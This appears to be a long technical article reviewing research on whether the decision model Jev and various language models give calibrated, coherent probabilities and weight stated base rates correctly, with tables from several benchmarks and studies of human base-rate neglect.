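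The problems with a clue also test whether Jev reports its confidence in the best answer. If it does, and that confidence is calibrated, its highest probability should average about 67%, because it was right 67% of the time. The published figures are compatible with this. Its two highest probabilities add up to 90.30% on average, so the highest averages between about 45% and 90%. Anyone with the individual answers could calculate the exact average.

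### Fair coins and identical options

A tie is a better test of the charitable reading. If two options are equally likely, neither is better than the other, so a model should give each 50% whichever quantity it reports.

In the best-known case, which Molas mentions, Jev gave heads 0.92 for a fair coin. This is weak evidence on its own, because it is one prompt that someone chose to share on X. Ding, Jin and Ji (2026), in *Bongard*, repeated the test more systematically with 18 questions in which every outcome was equally likely, and Jev gave heads 0.80 on their coin question.

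They summarised the 18 questions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 for a perfect match and about 0.2 when a fair coin is given a 0.80 chance of landing on one side, as Jev did. Jev's average was 0.769, so its typical answer was further from an even split than its answer about the coin. Munot mentions a similar result by Qiang Liu, who found that Jev gave unequal probabilities to the six faces of a fair die.

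Ding and colleagues also tested Bongard, their own open decision model, which had an average divergence of 0.0009. The comparison favours Bongard because they trained it partly on exact probability distributions. But Bongard, like Jev, answers in a single pass without writing text. Decision models can therefore report an even chance, and Jev's failure must have a more specific cause.

Munot created ties without mentioning probability. He took real questions, such as which passage supports an answer, and offered the model five identical copies of one correct option. The copies differed only in position and in a random name, so each should have received 20%. He also rotated the order so that every copy appeared once in every position.

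Jev's highest and lowest probabilities for the copies differed by 17 to 26 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset. In one example, Jev gave five copies of a passage about Shirley Temple probabilities of 0.43, 0.11, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.22. It picked the first copy in 66% of its answers on the dataset containing that example, and the last copy in 56% of its answers on a dataset of human rights cases. Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions had larger average gaps, of 37 to 79 points, and nearly always picked the first copy.

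The charitable reading cannot fully explain these results. Jev favoured one side of a fair coin and one of several copies of the same passage, even though no option was better than the others. Some of the preference comes from the order of the options, and some may come from the words themselves. Ding and colleagues point out that probabilities read from a language model's next-token scores depend on the position of an option and on how common its label is. Nobody outside TypeSafe knows how far this applies to Jev.

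The charitable reading may still explain part of the error. Jev's preference among identical copies was much weaker than its preference for the most common label in the bag, so it seems to respond to whether one option is ahead. It also strongly favored one option when several different options were correct. For example, working out whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older requires both players' dates of birth, which were in separate passages. Munot asked for every passage that supported the answer, and Jev gave Rubin's passage 0.93 and Sharapova's 0.07.

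Across all lists with two correct passages, the weaker one received an average probability of 0.17. After Munot removed the stronger passage, that average rose to 0.66. A low probability in a choice question can therefore simply mean that another option did slightly better.

### Asking about one option at a time

Noul questions avoid much of this ambiguity because the user can choose exactly which statement they want a probability for. For the example bag, the correct probability is 40% for "The ticket has label A" and 100% for "A is the most likely label". Duan and colleagues gave Jev their ticket problems only as choice questions, so their results do not show whether it would have done better with four separate statements.

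There is some evidence that it would. Molas cites an experiment in which noul answers were much better calibrated than choice answers on the same problem, and asks what "calibrated probabilities" can mean if they depend on the type of question. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of early research on Jev, describes a similar result from a study that simulated a population experiment. Calibration was much better when the study asked one noul question per option and rescaled the answers to add up to 100% than when it asked a single choice question. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Jev's yes-or-no and choice answers disagreed in tests run the week it was released.

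Noul answers also have problems. Munot also turned the lists with several correct options into separate yes-or-no questions. Jev's calibration error on these was only 3 to 9 percentage points, but most of the answers were easy rejections with a probability below 0.1. Without those, the error was 9 to 12 points.

The wording also affected Jev's answers. Jev gave a probability of 0.31 that Rubin's passage supported the answer and 0.14 that Sharapova's did. When Munot asked instead whether each passage had information that answered part of the question, the probabilities rose to 0.63 and 0.52. A noul question specifies more precisely which event the model should judge, but the user has to describe that event carefully.

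### When the text leaves the probabilities out

In the ticket problems, the text supplies every number, so a model only has to combine them. Most users have a description of a case but no likelihoods. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this situation. The benchmark calculates the exact probabilities of the outcomes but does not show them to the models.

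They did this by inventing three small worlds and writing down all the rules. In one of them, whether a paper is accepted depends on eight factors, such as novelty and technical validity, and on a hidden random adjustment. The model reads a memo that describes some of the factors and estimates the probability of acceptance. Many states of the world can produce the same memo. The correct probability is the total probability of the states that fit the memo and in which the paper is accepted, divided by the total probability of all the states that fit the memo.

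Another world works like a textbook exercise on Bayes' theorem. The prior probability that an AI worker hid a secret letter in a 16-letter file name is 50%. If it did, the letter's position depends on the type of report. The memo narrows the secret down to, say, four possible letters.

The letter at the right position is certain to be one of those four if the worker hid the secret, but has only a 4/26 chance of being one of them if the file name is random. Finding one of the four there therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 6.5 and a posterior of 87%. Any other letter makes the posterior zero. The memo does not specify which position matters, so a model has to work that out from labelled examples. The third world is about companies that may default on their debts.

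Dai and colleagues put these questions to Jev as noul questions. The charitable reading therefore does not apply, since the model has to give the probability of one named event. They scored each answer q against the true probability p with the KL divergence:

p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

In the peer-review world, Jev's average divergence was 0.248 without labelled examples and 0.203 with 50. The second figure is still a large error, about the same as giving a fair coin a 79% chance of landing heads. But it is much lower than the 0.358 that a model would get by answering 24.1%, the share of papers accepted, every time (calculated from the benchmark's published figures). Jev therefore got useful information from the memos, even without examples.

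GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI language model that thought before answering, started ahead of Jev with a divergence of 0.199. With 50 examples, its divergence rose to 0.411, which is worse than repeating the base rate. Luna's results varied a lot between runs and between worlds, and in the credit world the examples helped both models, Jev more than Luna. Still, thinking did not give Luna anything like the advantage it gave language models on the ticket problems. Thinking helps a model calculate with probabilities given in the text, but the ticket problems do not test how well a model estimates probabilities from a description.

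Dai and colleagues also compared 16 models, each with 25 labelled examples. GPT-5.6 Terra was the most accurate in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the most accurate in the other two worlds. Both are language models that thought before answering. Decision models, including Jev, usually offered the best accuracy for their price. Sonnet's list price for input is almost 50 times Jev's, and users also pay for the text Sonnet generates.

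In the world of hidden letters, extra examples barely changed Jev's divergence. Jev probably did not work out which position in the file name mattered, although 50 examples made this possible. This fits TypeSafe's advice to keep to quick judgments.

None of these requests stated a base rate in words. The labelled examples implied one, since about 12 of every 50 papers were accepted. Jev's improvement in peer review could come from learning how rare acceptance is, from learning which factors matter, or from both. Adding the sentence "24% of submissions are accepted" to the requests that had no examples would show how much of the improvement Jev could get from the base rate alone.

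## Do a decision model's probabilities fit together?

When nobody knows the correct probability for a text, a tester can still ask a model several related questions and check whether the answers are coherent. This matters for priors because Bayes' theorem follows from a rule about how probabilities fit together. The probability that H and E are both true can be written in two ways:

P(H and E) = P(E) × P(H | E)

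P(H and E) = P(H) × P(E | H)

Setting the right-hand sides equal and dividing by P(E) gives Bayes' theorem. In the factory example, H is a defective part and E is a flag. The two products are 5.52% × 29% and 2% × 80%, and both come to 1.6%.

Suppose a model gets three of these numbers right but answers 50% when asked how likely a flagged part is to be defective. Then 5.52% × 50%, or 2.76%, of all parts would be both defective and flagged, which is more than the 2% that are defective at all. Working backwards from the 50% gives a defect rate of 3.45%. The model therefore has two priors, the 2% it gives when asked directly and the 3.45% implied by its other answers, and new evidence will lead to different posteriors depending on which one the user starts from.

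### Three labels that add up to 114%

*Beyond Calibration* tests Jev on 160 texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For 100 of them, the model judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. Jev answered ten separate questions about each text. For each label, it gave the probability that the label applied, that it did not apply, and that one of the other two applied. The tenth was a choice question with all three labels. Every question repeated the definitions and the rule that exactly one label applies.

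A coherent model's three answers to "Is the label X?" must add up to 1 for every text, so they average 1/3 whatever the correct labels are. Jev's answers averaged 0.380, so their sum averaged 1.14, and it was above 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. A gambler who accepted these probabilities as fair prices would pay an average of $1.14 per text for three tickets, one for each label. Only the correct label's ticket pays out $1, so the gambler would lose an average of 14 cents per text, whichever labels were correct.

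Errors were smaller for negation. The sum of Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Random variation between identical calls would explain a difference of only 0.013. Most of the error came from the same excess on single labels, since the negated statements averaged 0.674, close to the required 2/3. "The label is either Y or Z" means the same as "the label is not X", but its probability averaged only 0.624.

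*Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev* (2026) describes a similar gap. On average, a broad category received less probability than its two narrower labels combined.

For comparison, *Beyond Calibration* asks the same questions of the language model Qwen3.8-27B with thinking turned off. One version takes the probability from the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the next token, and the other asks the model to write its probabilities down. The table covers 480 pairs, each a statement and its negation.

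| | Jev | Qwen, token scores | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with both answers above 50% | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both answers below 50% | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev was the most coherent of the three. But Qwen's two versions erred in opposite directions, so much of Qwen's incoherence depends on how one extracts the probabilities, not only on the model's understanding.

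Jev's errors on negation were largest when its predictions were uncertain. They averaged 0.142 when its probability for the label was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when that probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. This is a problem for anyone who supplies a prior, because priors matter most for ambiguous texts.

### The product rule

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested the identity behind Bayes' theorem more directly. The 2,500 test inputs have labels arranged in two levels, such as "distance" within the category "numeric". Joy asked Jev for the category, for the fine label directly, and for the fine label on the assumption that a given category was correct. Every distance is numeric, so "numeric and distance" is the same event as "distance", and the identity becomes:

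P(distance) = P(numeric) × P(distance | numeric)

One input was the question "How far is the service line from the net in tennis?" Asked directly, Jev gave "distance" a probability of 0.83. In two steps, it gave "numeric" a probability of 0.71, then "distance" a probability of 1.0 assuming the answer was numeric. The product is 0.71, so the odds of "distance" are about twice as high from the direct answer as from the two steps.

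Both routes lead to the right label here, but they could lead to different labels after an update. Suppose the user finds evidence that is four times as probable if the answer is not a distance as it is if the answer is a distance. The probability of "distance" would fall from 0.83 to 0.55 on one route and from 0.71 to 0.38 on the other, where "distance" would no longer be the more likely answer.

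The disagreement was usually larger than in this example. Joy compared the category probabilities that Jev gave directly with the totals of its fine-label probabilities within each category. The table shows how much probability would have to move between categories to make the two agree, and how often Jev chose the correct fine label by each route. In the two-step route, Joy multiplied the probabilities for every category and picked the label with the highest product.

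| Task | Probability to move | Correct, direct | Correct, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 22% | 72.2% | 60.4% |
| Requests to a home assistant | 26% | 83.3% | 66.9% |
| Requests to an assistant | 35% | 91.0% | 68.1% |

Some of this comes from the category names. For "can you help me pay my electricity bill", Jev gave the correct label, "pay bill", a probability of 1.0 when asked directly. When asked for the category, it favored "utility" and gave "banking" zero. The dataset puts "pay bill" under banking, so the product for that label was also zero. "Utility" is a reasonable category for an electricity bill, and clearer category descriptions might have prevented the error.

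Conditional questions can also ask the model to suppose something that contradicts the text, which is why *JevBench* does not test the product rule. If an email is plainly about a bill, "assuming this is about travel, which label applies?" has no sensible answer. In Joy's test, answers to such questions have little effect as long as Jev gives the wrong category a probability near zero, because the product is then near zero too. But the conditional questions also had different option lists from the direct ones, so the results do not isolate the effect of the supposition. They measure how much the probabilities would disagree if a user split a decision into these steps.

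A disagreement also isn't enough to tell which answer is better. Joy ran the same test on Laya, a small open decision model, and the two-step route raised its accuracy on requests to an assistant from 23.1% to 44.4%. Laya was poor at choosing among 150 labels at once and did better with shorter lists.

### Fifty laws and a model that ignores its input

JevBench tests 21 openly released models against 50 laws of probability and choice. The models accept requests in Jev's format, but JevBench does not test Jev itself. The test texts are invented business cases, such as customer complaints and incident reports. A model passes a test if its answers come within five percentage points of satisfying the law. The table gives the average pass rate for each group of laws.

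| What the laws concern | Example | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Other questions in the request | Adding a question does not change the answer to another | 97% |
| The list of options | An off-topic option leaves the ratios between the others unchanged | 76% |
| Logical order | "A and B" is no more probable than A | 75% |
| Wording | A paraphrased question gets the same answer | 74% |
| Addition | A statement and its negation add up to 100% | 37% |

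Every model did worst on the addition tests. Some tests negated a question with a template, for instance by asking whether "yes" would be a false answer to it. Models passed only 7% of these, compared with 42% of tests with negations in natural wording. In 87% of the failures with templates, the model gave the question and its negation probabilities on the same side of 50%. A model would produce this pattern if the word "false" had no effect on its answers.

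A model can score well on JevBench without being useful. As a baseline, JevBench includes a program that ignores the text and gives every possible answer the same probability. It scored 89.4, while the best real model scored 83.9. The program satisfies the negation law because it gives a statement and its negation 50% each, which adds up to 100%, and it passes every test in four of the five groups. But its accuracy is 39.8%, the same as guessing, and it would give the same answer for a stated defect rate of 2% as for one of 20%. JevBench cannot detect this last fault because it never changes the text between related questions.

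### How an irrelevant option changes the odds

Dropping an option from a choice question resembles an update. If A, B and C are the possible causes of a fault, and a mechanic rules out C, the ratio of A's probability to B's should stay the same. Adding C back should not change the ratio either. Economists and psychologists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, used 299,463 calls to test whether adding an option changes the relative odds Jev gives to the existing ones. They pre-registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. For each text, they offered Jev the correct label and the strongest wrong label, then added a third option. They measured the change in log-odds between the original two labels on the 647 texts where both had at least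 a 5% chance.

Every kind of added option shifted the odds between the original two labels. On the two main datasets, adding a news topic unrelated to the text typically shifted the odds by 0.20 to 0.23 nats, excluding random variation between calls, even though the topic received at most 0.1% of the probability. Adding a label that resembled one of the original two shifted them by 0.24 to 0.32 nats.

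Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label had the largest effect, at 0.43 to 0.52 nats, but much of this is legitimate. The paraphrase names the same event as the wrong label, so it should take probability from that label and leave the correct label's probability unchanged. Jev came close to this, as the correct label's average probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640.

Long lists of options cause larger shifts. With 255 options, most of them unrelated to the text, the typical shift reached 1.02 nats. Rajput and colleagues calculate that a shift of 0.3 nats would move a probability of 0.70 to between 0.63 and 0.76, and a shift of 1 nat would move it to between 0.46 and 0.86.

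Asking a separate noul question about each option nearly removed the dependence, with shifts of at most 0.02 nats. But choosing the option with the highest probability of "yes" gave accuracy 8.7 percentage points lower than asking a choice question. The probabilities from separate questions also don't have to add up to 1, as the three-label test showed. Kev, the early open reproduction of Jev, scores each option independently, and adding an option moved its odds by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats. Its accuracy fell more than Jev's when the list grew to 255 options.

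### When "A and B" beats "A"

The probability that two claims are both true can't be higher than the probability of either one. If a model gives "defective" a probability of 20% and "defective and flagged" 30%, the implied chance that the camera flags a defective part is 30/20, or 150%, which no Bayesian update can use.

People often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, which breaks a basic rule of probability. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed this with a problem that asks whether it is more probable that a person has a certain job, or that the person has that job and belongs to an activist group. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* includes this problem and an edited version of it. Jev answered the original correctly in all 500 responses and the edited version wrongly in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. Jev may have learned the familiar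 example without learning the rule, but two problems are not enough to establish that.

The researchers then wrote 30 more scenarios, varying the subject, wording, language and plausibility of the added detail. Jev broke the rule in 54% of 15,000 responses, slightly more than the 50% expected from random guessing. Its errors depended strongly on the scenario, with every response correct in eleven scenarios and every response wrong in nine. The order of the options also affected the results, and reversing it changed the accuracy from 0% to 100% in two scenarios.

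These were choice questions, so Jev picked the more probable of two statements instead of giving each a probability. The statements also overlap, whereas the options of a choice question normally exclude each other. Separate yes-or-no questions are a better guide to whether an update would run into impossible numbers. In the three-label test, "the label is X" implies "the label is not Y", so the first statement can't be more probable than the second. Jev broke this kind of rule by more than five percentage points in only 8.4% of checks. The open models in JevBench did worse on real conjunctions of two statements, failing 45% of tests.

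### Which failures would spoil an update

Log-odds put these errors and the effect of a prior on the same scale. Moving from the retailer's spam rate of 50% to the law firm's 10% should change the log-odds of every answer by 2.197 nats. An extra option that shifts the log-odds by 0.2 or 0.3 nats causes an error about a tenth that size, which most users can ignore. A shift of 1 nat from a very long list is almost half the effect of the prior, which is too large for most users to ignore.

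Jev's answer to a question differed from the answer implied by the question's negation by 0.41 nats on average. This gap matters less if the user always asks the question in the same form. Suppose Jev's log-odds for "this is spam" are always 0.4 nats too high. The error is then the same under both spam rates, so it cancels when the user compares the answers, and a correction fitted to labelled emails would remove it. Jev's excess on single labels is not quite as regular. It is larger near 50% than near 0% or 100%, so part of it would remain when a new prior moves an answer from one range to the other.

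Mixing question types is riskier. In the three-label test, Jev's noul and choice answers for the same label differed by 0.091 on average, and rescaling the noul answers to add up to 1 did not reduce the gap. According to *Beyond Calibration*, TypeSafe's documentation warns that such answers may not agree and advises against using a threshold from one question type for another. A user who takes a prior from a noul question and a likelihood from a choice question would carry this disagreement into the posterior. Multiplying Jev's category probabilities by its conditional probabilities is worse still, because doing so lost many correct answers in Joy's test.

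Decision models often stay accurate even when their probabilities don't fit together. Rajput and colleagues found that adding an unrelated third option changed Jev's top choice in about 6% of the banking texts but hardly changed overall accuracy. Among the 14 models in JevBench that build on text-generating language models, accuracy stayed between 82% and 89% while coherence ranged from 64 to 84. Incoherence therefore matters little for a program that only sends each ticket to the most likely department. But Duan and colleagues point out that any program that averages probabilities or applies a threshold to them inherits their errors, and the same is true of a program that updates them.

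Ordinary language models also give incoherent probabilities, including when they forecast real events. In the test by Rajput and colleagues, adding one option shifted a small Qwen model's odds by 0.70 to 1.10 nats, at least twice as far as Jev's in most comparisons. Larger models can do better. *Beyond Calibration* cites a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1. Switching from Jev to a language model may therefore make the probabilities more or less coherent, depending on the model and how the user obtains them.

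Users can avoid some incoherence without switching. A user who needs probabilities for both a category and its fine labels can ask one choice question about the fine labels and add up their probabilities. Joy proposes testing this approach. For the tennis question, it gives "numeric" a probability of 0.83, all of it from "distance", so the product rule holds exactly. The sum can still be wrong, but the user has only one prior to update.

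## Telling a model what share of the texts is AI-written

In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock of the University of Potsdam tested whether six open-weight language models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, respond coherently to a stated prior. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Each model saw the same text twice, once after reading that AI had written 20% of the texts in the study and once after reading that it had written 80%. Nothing else changed, and Laubrock compared the two answers.

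Laubrock tested each model before and after post-training. Before post-training, a base model has only learned to predict how a text continues. Post-training turns it into an assistant by having it imitate example dialogues and then, usually, by rewarding better answers. The base models gave too little weight to the stated share of AI-written texts, and most of the post-trained models gave it too much.

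### From two words to log-odds

The test used 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 summaries of textbook chapters, some written by people and some by AI. Students wrote the human chat messages for the study, so no model can have seen them in training.

The prompt ended by asking for one word, "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI). The models did not write anything. Laubrock took the probability that each model gave to the two words as the next word, and calculated:

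ln P("KI") − ln P("Mensch")

If we ignore all other words, this is the log-odds of "AI". Duan and colleagues use the same step to turn a language model into a decision model, so the results are relevant to decision models too.

When the stated share of AI texts rises from 20% to 80%, the prior odds go from 1 to 4 up to 4 to 1, which is a factor of 16. In log-odds, the change is:

ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) = ln 4 − ln(1/4) = ln 16 = 2.77 nats

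The answer for every text should move by this amount, even if the model misreads the text.

That is useful here because the models were bad at the task. After post-training, Qwen3 8B gave an AI-written newspaper segment higher log-odds of "AI" than a human-written one in only about 24% of pairs, whereas guessing would give 50%. The text contained enough information to do better, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies separated the newspaper segments almost perfectly.

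### Too little weight before post-training, too much after

The base models moved by 0.18 to 1.40 nats on average, or 6% to 51% of the reference value of 2.77. If a text carries no evidence either way, a model with no other leaning towards "human" or "AI" should answer with the stated share, 20% in one case and 80% in the other. With a shift of 0.18 nats, its answers would be 48% and 52%, and with 1.40 nats, 33% and 67%.

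After post-training, five of the six models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93 nats, or 1.3 to 3.9 times the 2.77 nats implied by Bayes' theorem. The table gives each model's shift divided by 2.77. The other columns convert the shifts into answers for the imaginary neutral text.

| Model | Ratio, base | Neutral text, base | Ratio, post-trained | Neutral text, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 48% and 52% | 3.84 | 0.5% and 99.5% |
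| Gemma 3 12B | 0.18 | 44% and 56% | 3.94 | 0.4% and 99.6% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.15 | 45% and 55% | 2.26 | 4% and 96% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.36 | 38% and 62% | 1.94 | 6% and 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.51 | 33% and 67% | 1.32 | 14% and 86% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.42 | 36% and 64% | 0.44 | 35% and 65% |

When told that four in five texts were AI-written, the post-trained Gemma models rated each text as almost certainly AI-written. OLMo 3 Think was the exception, and its answers hardly changed. Its developers trained it to reason before answering, which this test did not allow. That might explain the difference, but one model is not enough to tell.

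Errors of this size would matter to the law firm that filters its email. Suppose a model correctly estimates an 80% chance that an email is spam when the stated spam rate is 50%. If the firm changes the stated rate to 10%, the estimate should fall to 31%. With OLMo 2's ratio before post-training, it would fall only to 64%, and with the ratio after post-training, it would fall to 5%.

Each model's ratio is also an average. Across the three collections of texts and the two orders of the answer options, post-trained Gemma 3 12B's shift ranged from 6.48 to 14.83 nats, and Apertus's from 3.06 to 8.85. A user who measured the weight on one kind of text could not safely assume it would be the same for another.

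### The same share in different words

In the main test, the sentence gave the share of AI texts before the share of human texts. Laubrock repeated the test on three models with the human share first. Both sentences contain the same information, so the order should make no difference.

| Model | Base, AI share first | Base, human share first | Post-trained, AI share first | Post-trained, human share first |
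|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 | 0.16 | 10.65 | 5.61 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 1.35 | 5.39 | 4.37 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.17 | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.48 |

*Average shift in nats; the reference value is 2.77.*

Swapping the two halves of the sentence nearly halved the shift in post-trained Gemma 3 4B. Gemma and OLMo 2 still went from underweighting to overweighting, and OLMo 3 Think still underweighted. But stating a milder share can compensate for a model's overweighting only if the wording also stays fixed.

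The order of the answer options also mattered, in some models more than the stated share. Laubrock measured both effects as shifts in the criterion, a term from signal detection theory for the amount of evidence a judge requires before giving one answer instead of the other, measured in standard deviations. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion by 1.19 on average. Asking "AI or human" instead of "human or AI" moved it by 0.78, although this change carries no information. In the OLMo 2 base model, the order moved the criterion by 3.11 and the stated share moved it by only 1.09.

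For this reason, Laubrock calculated the shift for each order separately and averaged the results. A shift calculated from only one order would combine the effect of the prior with the model's preference for a position.

Telling a model that 50% of the texts were AI-written moved the criterion by 0.42 compared with not stating a share. This shift may be reasonable, because a model that otherwise assumes most texts are human-written should change its answers when told that half are AI-written.

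A large shift in log-odds can also leave the final answers unchanged. Post-trained Qwen3's log-odds shifted by 3.67 nats, but its criterion moved by only 0.07, because it gave nearly every text the same answer under either share. The new base rate would hardly affect a program that records only whether the answer is "human" or "AI", but it would greatly change the results of one that multiplies the probability by a cost.

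### Separating the weight of the prior from the weight of the text

A large shift could mean that a model pays more attention to the base rate. It could also mean that the model gives more extreme answers to everything. A simple formula separates the two:

log-odds of the answer = w × log-odds of the stated share + s × evidence in the text + b

Here w is the weight of the prior, s is the weight of the text, and b is a constant lean towards one answer. When only the stated share changes, the last two terms cancel and the shift is w × 2.77, so the shift measures w. When only the text changes, only the middle term varies, so the spread of a model's answers across texts shows how strongly it responds to differences between them.

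If post-training multiplied all of a model's log-odds by three, both w and s would triple. The model would still rank the texts in the same order and give the prior the same weight relative to the text. But a model that had correctly answered 20% and 80% for a neutral text under those priors would now answer 1.5% and 98.5%. Someone who looked only at the shift would wrongly conclude that the model had learned to use base rates.

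The log-odds did vary more in the post-trained models. Among texts of the same class, meaning all human or all AI, their standard deviation was 0.21 to 0.53 nats in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 nats in the post-trained ones. Laubrock therefore also divided each model's shift by this spread, which gave shifts of 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations for the base models and 2.0 to 5.3 for the post-trained ones. By this measure, the base rate still had more influence after post-training in five of the six families, but the increase was much smaller.

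The raw shift can be misleading. With the human share named first, OLMo 2's shift more than tripled during post-training, from 1.35 to 4.37 nats, but it barely changed relative to the spread, going from 2.5 to 2.4 standard deviations. Post-training had made OLMo 2's answers more extreme without giving the base rate more weight relative to the text. In Gemma 3 4B, the shift relative to the spread rose from 0.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, so the base rate did gain weight relative to the text.

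The two cases need different corrections. Dividing all of OLMo 2's log-odds by 1.58 would reduce its average shift for that wording to 2.77 nats and shrink its responses to texts in the same proportion. A slope below 1 in Platt scaling has this effect. A single slope may not work for a model like Gemma 3 4B, because the slope that weights the prior correctly could give the text too little weight.

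The formula also assumes that w is the same for every text. This was nearly true in the base models, where the standard deviation of the shift across texts was only 0.08 to 0.33 nats. After post-training, the standard deviation reached 3.14 nats in some conditions. Laubrock concludes that the stated share no longer acted as a uniform adjustment.

That conclusion needs some qualification, because the shifts were also much larger after post-training. Dividing the average standard deviation by the average shift gives 18% to 44% for the base models and 13% to 32% for the post-trained ones, and this ratio did not rise in any of the six. Relative to the size of their shifts, the post-trained models were therefore at least as uniform as the base models. The absolute variation still matters to a user, because a difference of 2 nats between two texts is almost as large as the whole effect the base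 rate should have had.

A new prior should also leave a model's ability to tell the two kinds of text apart unchanged, and it mostly did. In the 14 comparisons where a model gave a reasonable mix of answers, raising the stated share reliably moved the criterion every time but reliably changed that ability only three times. So even models that gave the base rate the wrong weight mostly used it in the right way, as a reason to answer "AI" more readily.

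### When the reference value is the wrong standard

Laubrock treats 2.77 nats as a reference point and does not claim that every sensible judge must reach it. The figure assumes a stable environment in which the stated share is accurate. If the environment changes, it can be reasonable to give the stated share less weight.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the stated share still holds, and that otherwise half of the texts are AI-written. A stated share of 80% then becomes an effective prior of 65%, and 20% becomes 35%. The log-odds of these two priors differ by 1.24 nats, which is 45% of the reference value and close to OLMo 3 Think's result.

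This argument does little to justify the weakest base models' results. The prompt gave the share for "this study" and didn't suggest that it might have changed, so a ratio of 0.06 would require almost complete distrust of the figure. Doubt of this kind also cannot explain overweighting, because a reader who suspects that the figure is out of date has a reason to move towards some other prior, but no reason to treat 80% as 99.6%.

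Laubrock speculates that post-trained models treat the sentence less as background information and more as a cue about the expected answer. An assistant that learned to look for what its user wants might well take "about 80% of these are AI-written" as a hint. This would explain why Gemma 3 4B gave the share so much more weight relative to the texts. The explanation is less necessary for OLMo 2, where more extreme log-odds account for most of the change.

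Laubrock searched the example dialogues used to train OLMo 2 and part of those used for Apertus, and found no requests to judge whether an AI had written a text. The two models therefore probably didn't learn their weights from practice on this task. It is unclear which stage of post-training caused the change, because the study compared the effect of the stated share only in base models and finished assistants.

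The base models put only about half of their probability on "Mensch" and "KI" combined, so treating the log-odds of the two words as a considered belief about the text is an idealisation. All six models are also small by current standards, and larger ones may weight a stated share differently.

### How people weight a stated prior

People also give information too much or too little weight, but studies usually find too little. Psychologists call it base-rate neglect when people underweight the prior, and conservatism when they underweight the evidence. A single answer is often not enough to tell the two apart. If someone's probability rises less than it should, they may have discounted the evidence or started from a lower prior than the experimenter assumed.

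Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, separated the two by asking people for a whole distribution. Participants adjusted eleven bars to show how likely they thought it was that 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of the chips in a bag of red and blue chips were red. They then saw four red chips and one blue chip, and adjusted the bars again.

The researchers fitted two numbers to each person's second drawing. The first, β, is the weight of the prior:

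effective prior = β × stated prior + (1 − β) × flat prior

At β = 1 the person uses the prior fully, and at β = 0 they reason as if every share of red chips had been equally likely from the start. The second number, γ, multiplies the count of chips. With γ = 0.5, a person who has seen four red chips and one blue chip updates as if they had seen two and a half chips.

When people had to come up with the prior themselves, they ignored it as a group: the value of β that best fitted their combined answers was 0, even though they had drawn that prior moments earlier. In another experiment, Howe and colleagues showed one group a ready-made prior that closely matched what the other group drew for itself. The combined β was 0.32 for the group that received the prior and again 0 for the group that did not. Among people who received the prior, 26% practically ignored it and 41% gave it nearly full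 weight, compared with 44% and 23% among those who drew their own.

Stating a prior explicitly therefore helps people, though they still underweight it on average. Among those who received the prior, 71% underweighted the evidence from the chips (γ below 1). People who underweighted the prior were no more or less likely to underweight the chips.

Language models may also discount their own priors. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports weights of 0.20 to 0.65 across nine models.

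The human figures are not directly comparable with Laubrock's ratios because Howe and colleagues mixed two distributions, while Laubrock measured a shift in log-odds. A β of 0.32 therefore does not mean that people moved 32% as far as they should have. The fitting procedure also kept β between 0 and 1, so it could not have shown whether any participants overweighted the prior as strongly as the post-trained Gemma models did.

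## Coin flips after a stated bias

Coin flips are a cleaner test than text because a coin's bias, its chance of landing on heads, determines the probability of every flip. An experimenter can therefore calculate the correct answer after any sequence of flips, as well as how much a new prior should change it. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) uses coins to compare how language models respond to a stated bias and to observed flips.

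Their results are already out of date, since the models are from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 12 billion parameters. The main ones were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMoE, Phi-2 and Phi-3.5 mini. Several were tested both before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training.

Gupta and colleagues gave each model the beginning of a sentence, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Like Laubrock, they compared only the probabilities of the two possible answers, "heads" and "tails". They rescaled these to add up to 100%, so 30% for "heads" and 10% for "tails" counted as a 75% chance of heads. They averaged the results over 50 wordings.

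With no information about the coin, every model favored heads. The researchers then added the sentence "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time." The base models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever X was. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when X was 0 or 100. In the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models did no better than smaller ones.

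Flips had much more effect. When the prompt listed earlier results ("heads, then on tails, then on tails"), just three flips brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's bias, although a gap remained even after 100.

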